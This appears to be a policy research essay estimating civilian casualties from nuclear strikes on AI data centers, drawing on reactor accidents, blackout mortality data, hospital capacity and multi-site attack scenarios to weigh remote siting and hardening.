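The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 is the worst reactor accident so far. It gave 134 plant and emergency workers acute radiation sickness, and 28 of them died within about four months. No resident of the surrounding area is known to have had it. A one-megaton surface burst can give a fatal dose to unsheltered people many miles away, although it produces only a small fraction of the cesium-137 that Chernobyl released.

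Soviet authorities moved about 115,000 people out of the area around Chernobyl in 1986, and governments relocated roughly 220,000 more in later years. Bodanski (2004), in *Nuclear Reactor Accidents*, reports that a smaller release forced 10,730 people to leave after tanks of radioactive waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Urals in 1957.

The clearest later effect was thyroid cancer in people who were children at the time, many of whom had drunk milk containing radioactive iodine. The United Nations committee on radiation attributes roughly 5,000 cases to the accident. Most patients survived after treatment. Keeping contaminated milk from children and giving them iodine tablets in time would have prevented many of these cancers.

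The number of other cancer deaths is much less certain, because most doses were low and cancer is common anyway. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposures. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the accident would cause about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a wide margin of error. Both figures come from models, since no one can identify most of the victims.

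The Chernobyl accident left about 4,000 square miles of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine with enough cesium for the authorities to impose strict radiation controls. Forty years later, Ukraine still keeps a zone of about 1,000 square miles closed, and Belarus has a large reserve on its side of the border.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan's nuclear safety agency estimated that they released 168 times as much cesium-137 as the Hiroshima bomb. Yet according to *Resilient Design in Nuclear Energy* (2023), international investigations found no deaths among residents directly due to radiation. The Hiroshima bomb killed far more people, so the amount of cesium released is a very poor guide to the number of deaths, although it does help indicate how long land will stay contaminated.

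The Fukushima evacuation killed many more people than radiation did. About 160,000 people left their homes. Around 50 hospital and nursing-home patients died during the first hurried evacuations or soon afterward, some after hours on buses without medical care. Fukushima prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths, mostly of old people, to the hardships that followed the disaster. Some of those who died had fled the tsunami rather than the reactors, so the nuclear accident did not cause all of these deaths.

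The prefecture estimates that 99.3 percent of evacuees received less than 3 millisieverts (0.3 rem) from radiation outside the body. If all 160,000 had received 3 millisieverts, OTA's range for fatal cancers would imply between 4 and 24 deaths. This suggests that for many frail people, being moved in a hurry was more dangerous than waiting a few days indoors would have been. It doesn't show that the evacuation was a mistake, because the evacuees would have received more radiation if they had stayed.

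Authorities also evacuated some people too late. The wind had carried contamination northwest, beyond the 20-kilometer evacuation zone, but officials did not begin evacuating people there until May. By then the accumulated dose in some places had reached an estimated 50 millisieverts. Parts of the northwest were still closed 11 years after the accident. Several thousand evacuees reported mental health problems linked to isolation, family separation and fear of radiation.

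### How far accidents are a guide to war

Both accidents happened in countries at peace, where buses, hospitals and undamaged towns were available and specialists could measure the contamination and try to limit it. After a nuclear explosion, many of those specialists might be dead or sheltering, and rubble might block the roads. More people would therefore probably die while evacuating or waiting to evacuate than accident records suggest. A nuclear explosion could also spread reactor material differently from a meltdown.

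The safest response would differ too. At Fukushima, healthy people near the plant could reduce their dose by leaving early. After a surface burst, most people downwind would be safer staying in a basement for at least the first two days, while the weapon's fallout is most intense, and leaving later.

People who shelter at first have more reason to leave later if the fallout includes material from a reactor. With fallout from the weapon alone, people in many places can begin to spend time outdoors after a couple of weeks. OTA warned that if a reactor's material were added, survivors would need to evacuate, decontaminate the area, or stay in shelters for months; few households have enough food and water to shelter that long.

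Simple measures could still save many lives. Chester and Chester judged that improvised protection for the nose and mouth could prevent nearly all deaths from breathing in particles from damaged reactors. Such protection would not stop gamma radiation from particles on the ground, so people would also need shelter. Iodine tablets protect only the thyroid, and only from radioactive iodine. Checks on milk, vegetables and water would be needed for much longer.

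### Zaporizhzhia and other plants in wartime

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the longest test of how a large nuclear plant fares in a war. Russian forces seized the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in early 2022, and it is now on the front line. Al-Monitor's *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) explains that the plant generates no electricity but still needs it to cool its fuel. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog.

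On November 25, 2026, the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant lost its last connection to the grid, reportedly because of military activity. It then depended on diesel generators for the 28th time since the invasion, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Staff turned off the heating on site and ran the cooling pumps only part of the time to save fuel. The IAEA estimated that the plant had enough diesel for more than ten days and tried to arrange a ninth local ceasefire for repairs to the power line.

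None of these power losses has caused a major release of radiation, which is evidence that a plant can survive years of nearby conventional fighting. But all six reactors are in cold shutdown, and most have been off since 2022, so their fuel gives off much less heat than fuel in a working reactor. A plant that supplied a data center would normally be running. Zaporizhzhia has also depended on repair crews, fuel deliveries and staff who keep coming to work. *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* (Katola, 2026) reports that the IAEA had recorded three staff deaths in less than two weeks, though only Russian officials had alleged one of them. After a nuclear explosion, fallout could keep workers away altogether.

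Attacks on or near other nuclear sites have also not caused a major release of radioactive material so far. In February 2025 a drone damaged the shelter over Chernobyl's ruined reactor, and the IAEA measured no rise in radiation outside. World Nuclear News reports that drones later flew within 100 meters of a spent-fuel store at the same site. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian uranium enrichment plants, with no measured rise in radiation beyond the sites. Enrichment plants hold uranium but not the fission products that build up in a working reactor, so those strikes are weak evidence about the effects of attacking a power plant.

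The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on nuclear power stations, and on military objectives at or near them, if the attack could release enough radioactivity to cause severe civilian losses. It makes an exception for a nearby objective that gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations, if an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A data center running military AI might fall under this exception. The Protocol also requires its members to try to avoid placing military objectives near nuclear power stations, which is a reason not to build a data center for military AI beside a reactor. China and Russia have joined the Protocol, but the United States has not ratified it.

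## How many people would die from the loss of power, water and medical care?

Past blackouts lasting about a day killed roughly 4 to 11 people per million affected. Several days of outages in freezing weather killed about 60 per million, and months of failed services after a hurricane killed about 900 per million. These numbers are small compared with the deaths from a large explosion in a crowded suburb, but they matter more at a remote site, because a grid can serve tens of millions of people who live far from the campus. The shortage of hospital beds for the injured could kill more people than the blackout, but those deaths are much harder to estimate.

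### Which power supplies are shared

Most AI campuses draw at least some of their electricity from the public grid, which also supplies homes, hospitals and water pumps. Developers often reuse the grid connections of closed coal plants near cities. NYU Tandon reports that data centers under development are twice as likely to be in cities that overlap with Energy Communities, areas where a 2022 federal policy encourages clean-energy investment. Chicago has 108 such projects, and Monroe, Louisiana, the small city nearest Meta's Hyperion campus, has 10. Power lines that once carried a coal plant's output into a city often still help supply it, so damage to them could cut power to the city as well as the data center.

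Other campuses burn gas on site, as Colossus 2 does. The Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026) mentions an analysis of 11 planned American data centers with their own gas plants. If such a plant has no connection to the grid, its loss leaves nobody else without electricity. But the pipeline that feeds it may also supply gas to heat homes and fuel public power stations.

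A power station that supplies only a data center is similar. The proposed Utah campus would have one, but the Susquehanna reactors beside Amazon's campus also supply the grid. Hydroelectric dams usually serve towns as well as any data centers that buy their power, and their reservoirs may hold drinking water. If an explosion broke a dam, the flood could kill people downstream. The Geneva Protocol that restricts attacks on nuclear power stations also covers dams because of this danger.

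People outside the data center campus would lose electricity if the explosion damaged lines, substations or power stations they share with it, or if the sudden drop in demand destabilized the grid. Losing the campus alone would not normally cause a shortage, since it would free up the power the campus had been using.

### How people die in a blackout

Some people depend on electricity to stay alive. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6 percent of New York households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, such as an oxygen concentrator or a home dialysis machine. Unlike hospitals, most homes have no backup generator.

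Heat and cold kill many others. Some people die trying to keep warm or make their own electricity, because generators, grills and car engines give off carbon monoxide, a gas with no smell that can quickly kill people in a closed room. Candles start fires, dark stairs cause falls, and failed traffic lights cause crashes. Ambulances may also take longer to arrive.

Nursing homes provide some of the clearest evidence because researchers can compare homes that lost power with homes that kept it in the same storm. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma in 2017. In homes that lost power, residents' deaths were about 25 percent higher in the first week and about 10 percent higher over 30 days. In Texas, 231 of 1,174 nursing homes reported losing power or water during the winter storm of February 2021. *Winter Storm Uri,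 Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that these losses raised their residents' death rate by 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 800 residents.

### Deaths in past blackouts

An official death toll usually includes only people whose deaths a doctor or investigator has linked to the disaster. Statisticians instead estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect for that time of year based on earlier years. The estimate includes deaths that nobody reported as related to the blackout, but it cannot show which individuals died because of it.

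**New York, August 2003.** The power failed on a hot afternoon and was not fully restored across the city until the following evening. *Lights Out*, by Anderson and Bell, modeled the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and day of the week. Accidental deaths rose by 122 percent during the blackout and other deaths by 25 percent, for a total of about 90 excess deaths. Deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, which suggests that the victims were not mainly people so ill that they would have died within days anyway.

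In February 2021, a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas power grid. *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand* reports that roughly 12 million people lost power over five days. The state's final count was 246 deaths, according to Svitek (2022) in The Texas Tribune. Nearly two-thirds died of cold. FOX 4's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm* adds that 19 died of carbon monoxide poisoning and 25 because an existing illness got worse, in some cases after they lost dialysis or oxygen treatment.

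The statistical estimates are much higher. BuzzFeed News (2021) used deaths from 2015 to 2019 to predict a normal week, removed deaths from COVID-19, and estimated 702 excess deaths in the week of the blackout alone, with a range of 426 to 978. Even the low end is well above the official total, which covers almost four months. Karlinsky's preliminary estimate, in *Texas Winter Storm & Power-Crisis*, was 814. These estimates include people killed by the storm in homes that still had power, so they overstate the number of blackout deaths.

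Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, and some places waited almost a year for electricity. The first official count was 64 deaths. The government then commissioned the Milken Institute School of Public Health's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, which estimated 2,975 excess deaths through February 2018 (range 2,658 to 3,290). The researchers used records going back to 2010 to predict how many people would have died without the hurricane, and adjusted for the roughly 8 percent of the population that had left the island.

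Most of these people's death certificates did not link their deaths to the hurricane. Most doctors had no formal training in filling out the certificates, and some were reluctant to blame the hurricane because the judgment seemed subjective or might expose them to lawsuits. The risk of death was highest and lasted longest in the poorest municipalities.

Statistical estimates can also disagree. A Harvard study put Hurricane Maria's death toll at more than 4,600. GW Today's *GW Researchers* quotes a member of the Milken team who blamed the difference on how Harvard had treated household size. A later review, summarized in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500.

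The deaths continued long after the storm. BuzzFeed News estimated 961 excess deaths in roughly the first six weeks, about a third of the Milken team's total for the whole period. A count that stopped after 30 days, as most nuclear casualty estimates do, would have missed most of the deaths.

In April 2025, a blackout of about ten hours hit Spain and Portugal in mild weather. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain by two days after the blackout, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. The authorities confirmed seven. Women aged 85 or older accounted for more than half of the excess deaths. Portugal had no clear increase. Spain's was no longer clear after a full week, perhaps because some of the victims were already close to death.

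The table divides each estimate by the number of people affected.

| Outage | Conditions | People affected | Excess deaths | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours, mild | About 45 million | 167 | 4 |
| New York City, 2003 | Just over a day, hot | About 8 million | 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to five days, freezing | About 12 million | 702 | 60 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Months, after a hurricane | 3.3 million | 2,975 | 900 |

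The death rate rises with the length of the outage, but the outages differed in other ways too. Cold caused many of the Texas deaths. The Puerto Rican figure also includes people who died in the hurricane or because roads, clinics and water systems had failed.

### What a nuclear explosion adds

A nuclear explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy similar to a radio wave that lasts a small fraction of a second. OTA knew of no evidence that it physically harms people, but it can put thousands of volts into equipment connected to power lines or antennas. The voltage rises about a hundred times faster than in a lightning strike, too fast for most lightning protection. Some equipment burns out, while some only shuts down and needs restarting.

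The reach of the pulse depends on the height of the explosion. For a surface burst, OTA estimates a field of tens of thousands of volts per meter where the overpressure is 10 psi, falling to thousands where it is 1 psi. The 1 psi distance is 7.4 miles for the one-megaton explosion in OTA's Detroit case, and would be a little under 2 miles for a 15-kiloton one. Air bursts in the lower atmosphere produce a weaker pulse. Explosions more than about 19 miles up produce a very strong pulse that can reach hundreds or thousands of miles. An explosion low enough to destroy a campus by blast would be far below that height, so its pulse would do most of its direct damage within a few miles.

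The blackout could still spread much farther than the pulse. OTA expected the explosion in its Detroit scenario to knock out a major part of the American grid immediately, through fallen lines and voltage surges in the wires. Ordinary faults can spread too. The 2003 blackout began when power lines touched trees in Ohio, and it affected 55 million people, including people in New York and Ontario.

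OTA's forecast that the main grid would be working again within a day dates from 1979, when far fewer pumps, controls and medical devices contained microchips. Even in that forecast, lightly damaged buildings wait several days for power. Replacing destroyed equipment could take much longer. The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that a new power transformer takes 128 weeks to arrive, almost two and a half years, according to an MMCG guide for data center lenders, though utilities can sometimes use spares or send power by another route.

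Fallout would delay repairs where it was heaviest. In one version of OTA's case, Detroit's city airport was in the path of the fallout. Its runways needed only minor clearing, but work could not begin for at least two weeks. Even then, workers would receive 100 rem during the third week, enough to make many of them sick. Crews would face the same problem at a substation in that area.

The blackout would also make it harder to shelter from fallout, since people might have to spend winter days in a basement without heat. Anyone who ran a generator or a grill there could die of carbon monoxide poisoning. People who need dialysis would soon have to choose between missing treatment and going out into the fallout.

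### How many people a blackout might kill

The rates from past outages give a rough idea of scale. The table applies them to four hypothetical blackouts after an explosion.

| Blackout | Rate used | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A county of 20,000 people, several freezing days | Texas | 1 |
| A region of 10 million people, one day | Spain and New York | 40 to 110 |
| 55 million people, one day | Spain and New York | 200 to 600 |
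| One million people, about six months | Puerto Rico | 900 |

In the worked example, a 15-kiloton explosion in a sparsely populated county killed about 110 residents, plus 500 workers if everyone on shift died. A one-day blackout across a large region could kill about 110 more people, and a wider or longer one could kill more than the explosion did, even counting the workers. The victims would mostly be old or ill people in cities that the siting policy was meant to protect. An outage confined to the county would cause almost no additional deaths.

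A one-megaton explosion in the suburb would kill at least 138,000 people, so even the largest figure in the table would add less than 1 percent to the toll.

Nobody can say in advance which of these blackouts the one after a strike would most resemble, because that depends on the local grid, the season and how soon crews could reach the damage. The death rates from these blackouts could be too low for a nuclear strike, because hospitals stayed open or help could come from outside, and nobody had to shelter from radiation. Puerto Rico's rate may be too high for a place with better roads and hospitals, or one that people could easily leave.

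The estimates also apply only to small attacks, because repair crews and supplies would run short if many regions were hit at once. For attacks of about 100 warheads or more, Daugherty and colleagues thought exposure, starvation and disease could cause as many casualties as the explosions, or more. OTA raised the same concern about fuel in its study of refineries.

### Water

Many campuses buy cooling water from the city, and some draw groundwater through their own lines. Their wastewater often goes to the local treatment plant. NYU Tandon found that local water shortages affect developers' choice of site less than electricity does, so a campus may share a supply already under strain. Destroying the campus would reduce demand for water, but damage to shared pumps, mains or treatment works would harm everyone who used them.

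A power outage alone often cuts off running water. The 2003 blackout shut down the pumps in New York buildings of more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. In OTA's Detroit case, water pressure returns only when the regional grid does, and areas with light or moderate damage wait several more days while crews find broken pipes and shut them off.

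When water pipes lose pressure, hydrants run dry and dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes. Utilities then tell people to boil their water, which is difficult without electricity or gas. If sewage treatment plants stop, sewage can also flow into rivers that supply towns downstream. Only 58 percent of New Yorkers in the city's survey had a flashlight and enough food and water for three days. Many of the rest would have to leave their shelters while the fallout was still dangerous.

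Fallout can also land on rivers and reservoirs. Many of the particles sink or get caught in a working treatment plant's filters, but some of the radioactive iodine, cesium and strontium dissolves. Water from deep wells and covered tanks is much safer at first. Radioactive iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so stored water becomes safer within weeks. Cesium and strontium last for decades, and rain can keep washing them into a reservoir from the surrounding land.

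Radioactive contamination can reach tap water far from its source. In March 2011, Tokyo found that its tap water, about 140 miles from the damaged Fukushima reactors, contained about twice Japan's radioactive iodine limit for infants. The city handed out bottled water, and the level fell below the limit the next day.

This suggests that a working water utility can prevent most of the harm by testing the water and supplying clean water to those who need it most. In the first days, more people would probably die because they had no safe water, or went out to find some, than from radiation in their drinking water. There is no good basis for estimating either death toll.

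### Burn beds and trauma care

The United States has very few beds for severe burns, though the count depends on the year and on what qualifies as a burn center. *Justification for a Nuclear Global Health Workforce* (2017) gives 128 centers with 1,835 beds. The National Academies' *Exploring Medical and Public Health Preparedness for a Nuclear Incident* (2019) gives 109 centers with about 900. In 1979, OTA put the number at 1,000 to 2,000 beds, so capacity has changed little in four decades.

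Most of these beds are already in use. *Vulnerability of populations and the urban health care systems* estimated in 2007 that fewer than 150 were free at any one time. *US Capacity for Burn Care in a Mass Causality Incident* (Green, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used weekly federal records of hospital beds and counted 150 burn centers in 104 metropolitan and smaller urban areas. Hospitals with burn centers typically had 81 percent of their intensive-care beds occupied. In three-quarters of the areas, these hospitals had open beds for at most 25 severely burned patients, and only 4 percent of the areas had enough for 50.

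A nuclear explosion in a large city would leave thousands of people needing burn treatment or intensive care. The 2026 review *Radiation emergency preparedness in the middle east* cites an American estimate for a 10-kiloton explosion. The injured would need 42,000 burn beds, compared with 1,333 in the whole country, and 134,000 intensive-care beds, compared with 61,000 available.

Surgeons would be just as scarce. Security Magazine (2011) describes a planning study of a 10-kiloton explosion in Washington, D.C., in which at least 930,000 people seek medical care. More than 70,000 need a hospital bed, but the city has only 3,600, and each available operating room has at least 1,000 severely injured patients waiting for it. The 2026 review gives an estimate of 352,000 people needing hospital beds, about five times as many, so these models are at best rough guides.

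The explosion could also destroy the hospitals best able to help. *Characteristics of Verified and Designated Burn Centers* found that 91 percent of burn centers are in urban areas and 87 percent share a site with a trauma center, a hospital equipped for the most serious injuries. One explosion could therefore leave a region without both its burn beds and its main trauma surgeons.

In the worked example, OTA's rates imply that a 15-kiloton explosion would injure about 24,000 people in the suburb, nearly three times the number killed. Adding all the untreated injured to the direct toll would count some deaths twice, because OTA's death rates closely match those from Hiroshima, where medical care had collapsed and the count included people who died of their injuries over the following weeks. OTA still expected many of those it listed as injured to die. Each additional tenth of the suburb's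 injured who died would add 2,400 deaths, far more than any of the hypothetical blackouts would add.

In the sparsely populated county, the same explosion would injure about 320 residents and possibly many workers. If a sixth of the injured residents had severe burns, they would need more intensive-care beds than the burn centers in almost any American city have open. Hospitals across several states could probably treat them all if aircraft and ambulances could reach them through the fallout.

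## Does building in remote places make a limited strike possible?

Remote siting could protect civilians better from an attack on a data center than from one on a missile silo. A silo is so strong that an attacker is likely to use explosions at ground level, which can spread fallout over hundreds of miles. A data center is an ordinary building, so destroying it wouldn't require a ground-level explosion. But an attack large enough to set back a country's AI by a few years would probably involve several dozen sites, and the strikes near cities could cause most of the deaths.

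### Is a data center like a missile silo?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang based their siting advice on the Cold War practice of keeping missile silos away from cities. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney gives similar advice to anyone who wants MAIM deterrence to work. He expects remote data centers to mean fewer deaths and a lower risk of escalation. He also recommends keeping them separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure.

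Studies of strikes on missile silos are a poor guide to how people near a data center would die. OTA explains that a surface burst, which produces the most fallout, has the best chance of destroying a silo with one explosion. This is one reason fallout caused most of the projected deaths in those studies.

In their 2025 report, the National Academies assume that hard targets generally require explosions at or near the ground, while higher explosions, which cause little fallout, are enough for "soft" ones. Nobody seems to have published a casualty estimate that applies this distinction to data centers, so what follows is inference. If data centers are soft targets and an attacker used a higher explosion, most deaths would come from blast and fire within several miles of the campus, and distance would protect people much more reliably than it would after a surface burst.

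The sparsely populated county in the worked example shows the difference. The table assumes a one-megaton explosion and a town of 10,000 people 20 miles directly downwind, with the mix of shelter that Daugherty and colleagues considered realistic.

| Deaths | Air burst | Surface burst |
|---|---|---|
| County residents killed by the explosion | 1,800 | 740 |
| Townspeople killed by fallout | few or none | about 5,500 |
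| Total | about 1,800 | about 6,200 |

Blast from the air burst would break windows out to about 12 miles, so a town 20 miles away would be fairly safe from it. That distance would give little protection from the surface burst's fallout if the wind blew toward the town. OTA expected fallout to weaken consistently with distance only beyond about 50 miles. The best argument for building data centers in remote places is that a buffer far too small around a silo might be enough around an ordinary building.

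An air burst would be worse for people close to the campus, though. In the worked example, a one-megaton air burst at the edge of a mid-sized city directly kills about two and a half times as many people as a surface burst. A strike on an ordinary building a few miles from a town would therefore be more dangerous to the town's residents than the silo studies suggest, although a strike 50 miles away would be less dangerous.

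Fallout could still be a danger at a remote site. The protection that distance offers depends on whether the attacker chooses a surface burst or an air burst, which the defending government does not control. Even if the attacker chooses an air burst, the weapon could explode lower than planned, or rain could bring down radioactive material.

The most extreme action on Delaney's list of ways a country might sabotage a rival's AI is a nuclear explosion high above the United States. It would damage electronics across much of the country, so no siting policy would help. His list also includes smaller nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure. He recommends neither, and thinks countries are much less likely to take these steps than to use cyberattacks or covert sabotage.

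### What if data centers move underground?

A government that expected attacks might make its data centers harder to destroy. Delaney suggests that the United States could continue developing AI in hardened underground data centers, or by spreading a model's training over many sites. He adds that this would take a lot of time, effort and money, and that computing is currently very centralized and fairly easy to destroy.

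Putting data centers underground would make them more like silos. This is also an inference, based on the same distinction between hard and soft targets. An attacker would have more reason to use explosions at or below ground level, which would bring back the danger from fallout, as in the National Research Council's estimates for remote underground sites. Hardening could therefore protect the computers but put more people downwind at risk.

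Building in remote places might still save lives if it deterred an attack. But a government could not count on this, because Cold War planners prepared to attack missile silos even though they were hardened.

Delaney suggests remote sites that a rival could sabotage with little loss of life to those who favor MAIM, and hardened data centers and investment in distributed training to those who want the United States to race ahead. A government might well combine remote sites with hardening, since both sound like sensible precautions. That combination would bring back much of the danger to people downwind that the silo studies found.

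### How many sites would an attacker have to hit?

A strike on one remote campus could kill relatively few people, but it might not delay a rival for long. Vogt and Kollars, in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, imagine an economy that depends heavily on "a few dozen" very large campuses. A quantitative model posted on an online forum in 2026 estimates that an attack meant to slow AI development would involve several dozen targets, counting parts of the chip supply chain as well as data centers.

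The model starts with a forecast of each country's computing capacity and of improvements in AI software. It then removes some of the capacity and calculates how much later the country would reach a given level of AI. In the model, even large attacks on computing delay superintelligence by only about one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years.

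The main reason is that the model assumes each year brings more new computing capacity than the year before, so the country soon replaces what it lost. The government can also give most of the surviving computers to its leading AI developer, which in some cases cancels nearly all of the delay.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the country keeps building at the planned pace. The author concedes that attacks would probably frighten off private investors, and that the government might or might not replace their money. If construction slowed, the delay would be longer. The author also assumes that the attacks succeed, and doesn't estimate casualties. The model is one person's forecast of a fast-changing technology, so the general scale of the results is more useful than the exact numbers.

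That scale is a serious problem for the idea of a limited strike. The author thinks a government could more easily present an attack as limited, and combine it with negotiations, if it hit only a handful of data centers. But an attack that small would probably cause only a short delay. A government that wanted a longer one might have to attack again a few years later, killing more people each time.

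A government might instead strike one remote campus to frighten its rival into negotiating, which would not require destroying much computing. One of the National Academies' scenarios is a similar strike, a single 20-kiloton explosion outside any urban area, meant to "demonstrate resolve". Remote siting does the most to keep the direct toll low in this kind of strike, but the rival could retaliate rather than negotiate.

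### How the deaths add up

To estimate the direct deaths from an attack on many sites, we can multiply the number of sites of each kind by the deaths at one of them and add the results:

D = Σ (nⱼ × dⱼ)

nⱼ is the number of sites of kind j, and dⱼ is the number of deaths at each such site. The table uses the overpressure model's results from the worked example and assumes 40 invented sites, with one air burst and 500 workers at each.

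| Sites in the county / at a city's edge / in a suburb | Deaths, 15 kt each | Deaths, 1 Mt each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 0 / 0 | 24,000 | 92,000 |
| 30 / 8 / 2 | 63,000 | 720,000 |
| 10 / 20 / 10 | 161,000 | 2.3 million |

If every site were in the sparsely populated county and the attacker used the smaller weapon, the strikes would still kill about 24,000 people, about 20,000 of them workers. If ten of the 40 campuses were still under construction, with 5,000 builders at each, the number of workers killed would rise to 65,000.

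In the middle row, three-quarters of the sites are remote, but the other ten cause about 90 percent of the deaths from the larger weapon. An attacker could avoid most of these deaths by sparing those ten sites. Sparing them would be easier if they ran ordinary websites and cloud storage than if they trained the most advanced models. So far, most of the largest American AI campuses are on the edges of cities or in smaller cities, and an attacker who spared them would leave much of the country's AI computing intact.

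Building new data centers in remote places does little to limit civilian casualties from a large attack if older ones near cities remain targets. Similarly, in the counterforce studies, strikes on bomber and submarine bases near cities kept casualties high, however isolated the missile silos were.

OTA's refinery study is a useful check on the higher figures. It estimated that 80 one-megaton air bursts over the United States would kill about 63,000 people per warhead, which is close to the table's bottom row (about 58,000) and well above its middle row (about 18,000). If AI campuses were as close to people as refineries were, the toll from an attack on 40 of them would resemble the bottom row. Remote siting could make the toll much lower, but it would still be substantial.

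The totals leave out fallout, mass fires, blackouts and deaths among the injured, so they could be too low, although they could also be too high if some sites are close enough together that the same residents are counted more than once. With 15-kiloton weapons, the middle row implies about 120,000 injured residents, plus any injured workers. Hospitals in other states might otherwise have taken burn patients, but after 40 explosions many of them would have casualties of their own.

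Help from places the attack had missed would also arrive more slowly. OTA expected people in undamaged areas to believe they were still in danger until it was clear the attacks had ended. Many would seek shelter or leave their cities, which would reduce aid. OTA thought the economy would probably shut down until most people could return to work.

Some defensive measures could put more places in danger. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to spread data centers over a wider area. This would keep more services running after an attack on a few of them and might convince an attacker that there were too many to destroy. But making each campus smaller would not make a nuclear explosion there any smaller. If a country split its computing among 80 sites instead of 40, with similar surroundings, an attack on all 80 would cause about twice as many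 direct deaths as an attack on all 40.

### Would a few dozen explosions affect the climate?

People far from the explosions could also die if smoke from the fires cooled the climate and reduced harvests. In the 1980s scientists warned that a large nuclear war could cause such a "nuclear winter". The National Academies reviewed the question in 2025 at the request of Congress, but they did no modeling of their own and did not link particular scenarios to climate outcomes. They also did not include a scenario with a few dozen explosions.

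| National Academies scenario | Warheads | In or next to urban areas |
|---|---|---|
| Large exchange between major nuclear powers | 2,000 | 400 |
| Exchange between the United States and China | 400 | 180 |
| Regional war, such as India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 |
| Single demonstration strike | 1 | 0 |

The National Academies cautioned that the number of warheads used could be less than half or more than double the number in the table. Half of the regional war scenario would still be 75 explosions, and that scenario uses only 20-kiloton weapons. This work therefore provides no good basis for estimating how much an attack on 40 data centers would cool the climate, or for ruling out an effect.

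The review helps explain why the answer depends on how much smoke reaches the stratosphere, the layer above most weather. Smoke there can block sunlight for years, whereas rain and other processes remove it from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly. It usually takes a large, intense fire with plenty of fuel to send smoke that high. The National Academies assumed that targets away from cities have less to burn than urban ones. Where fuel is thin, the fire may spread as a wind-driven line instead of merging into a firestorm. Forty explosions at remote campuses would therefore probably put less smoke into the stratosphere than 40 over cities.

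The sites near cities also matter for the amount of smoke. In the middle row of the casualty table, ten of the 40 sites are in a suburb or at the edge of a city, which is half the number of urban explosions in the regional scenario. Weapons larger than 20 kilotons could each burn a larger area. The amount of smoke would also depend on how well the suburbs burned, and the National Academies consider the fuel in such areas poorly understood. They add that past city fires may be a poor guide, because building materials and fire safety have changed.

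The risk to the climate would be much greater if the attack led to a wider war. The US–China scenario has ten times as many explosions as the 40-site example, and nearly half of those explosions are in or next to urban areas.

### Do remote sites stay remote?

A data center can attract people to a place that had few when the developer chose it, most quickly during construction. If 5,000 builders slept in temporary housing a mile from the campus, a 15-kiloton air burst at night would kill about 2,500 of them under the overpressure model, compared with about 110 residents of the surrounding county. If the housing were three miles away, the blast would probably kill almost none of them, but a one-megaton explosion would still kill about half. Moving the housing is much cheaper than moving the campus, but it protects the builders only from smaller weapons and only while they are off duty.

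The effect after construction is probably smaller. A finished data center employs few people, so it is unlikely to turn farmland into a suburb by itself. If the county's population doubled, the smaller explosion would kill about 220 residents instead of 110. The population would have to grow 25-fold to match the density at the city's edge in the worked example. A new housing development beside the campus would raise the death toll more than slow growth across the county, but local zoning could prevent such a development.

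Rural campuses may also attract other data centers, which can share power lines and construction crews. Vogt and Kollars describe the building boom as a permanent change in where critical infrastructure is located. But the new rural sites add to the crowded hubs instead of replacing them, so for now they put more places in danger without ending the danger to the old ones. The best hope for avoiding strikes on cities is that the new campuses become so much larger that the old ones no longer matter to an attacker.

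Distance from a capital can also create new military problems. Vogt and Kollars note that Taiwan is building data centers in the south, away from crowded Taipei. They think this could give China a reason to seize territory there, although most invasion scenarios focus on major ports and the area around Taipei. In Malaysia, the state of Johor has attracted American and Chinese data centers because neighboring Singapore has limited room for them, but those sites are still close to Singapore's residents.

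### Does a lower death toll make an attack more likely?

Even if remote siting reduces the number of deaths in an attack, it could make an attack easier to order. This is similar to what economists call moral hazard, where people take more risks when they are protected from the consequences. Here one government pays for the remote siting, and its rival may feel freer to attack.

A rough formula helps separate the two effects:

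E = p × (D + q × W)

E is the expected number of deaths, p is the probability of a strike, D is the number of deaths from the strike, q is the chance that the strike leads to a general nuclear war, and W is the number of deaths in that war.

If a general war were impossible, the case for remote siting would be very strong. With 500 workers on site, a 15-kiloton explosion kills about 8,900 people in the suburb and 610 in the county. Moving the campus would therefore reduce expected deaths unless it made a strike almost 15 times as likely. Siting alone seems very unlikely to make leaders that much more willing to attack.

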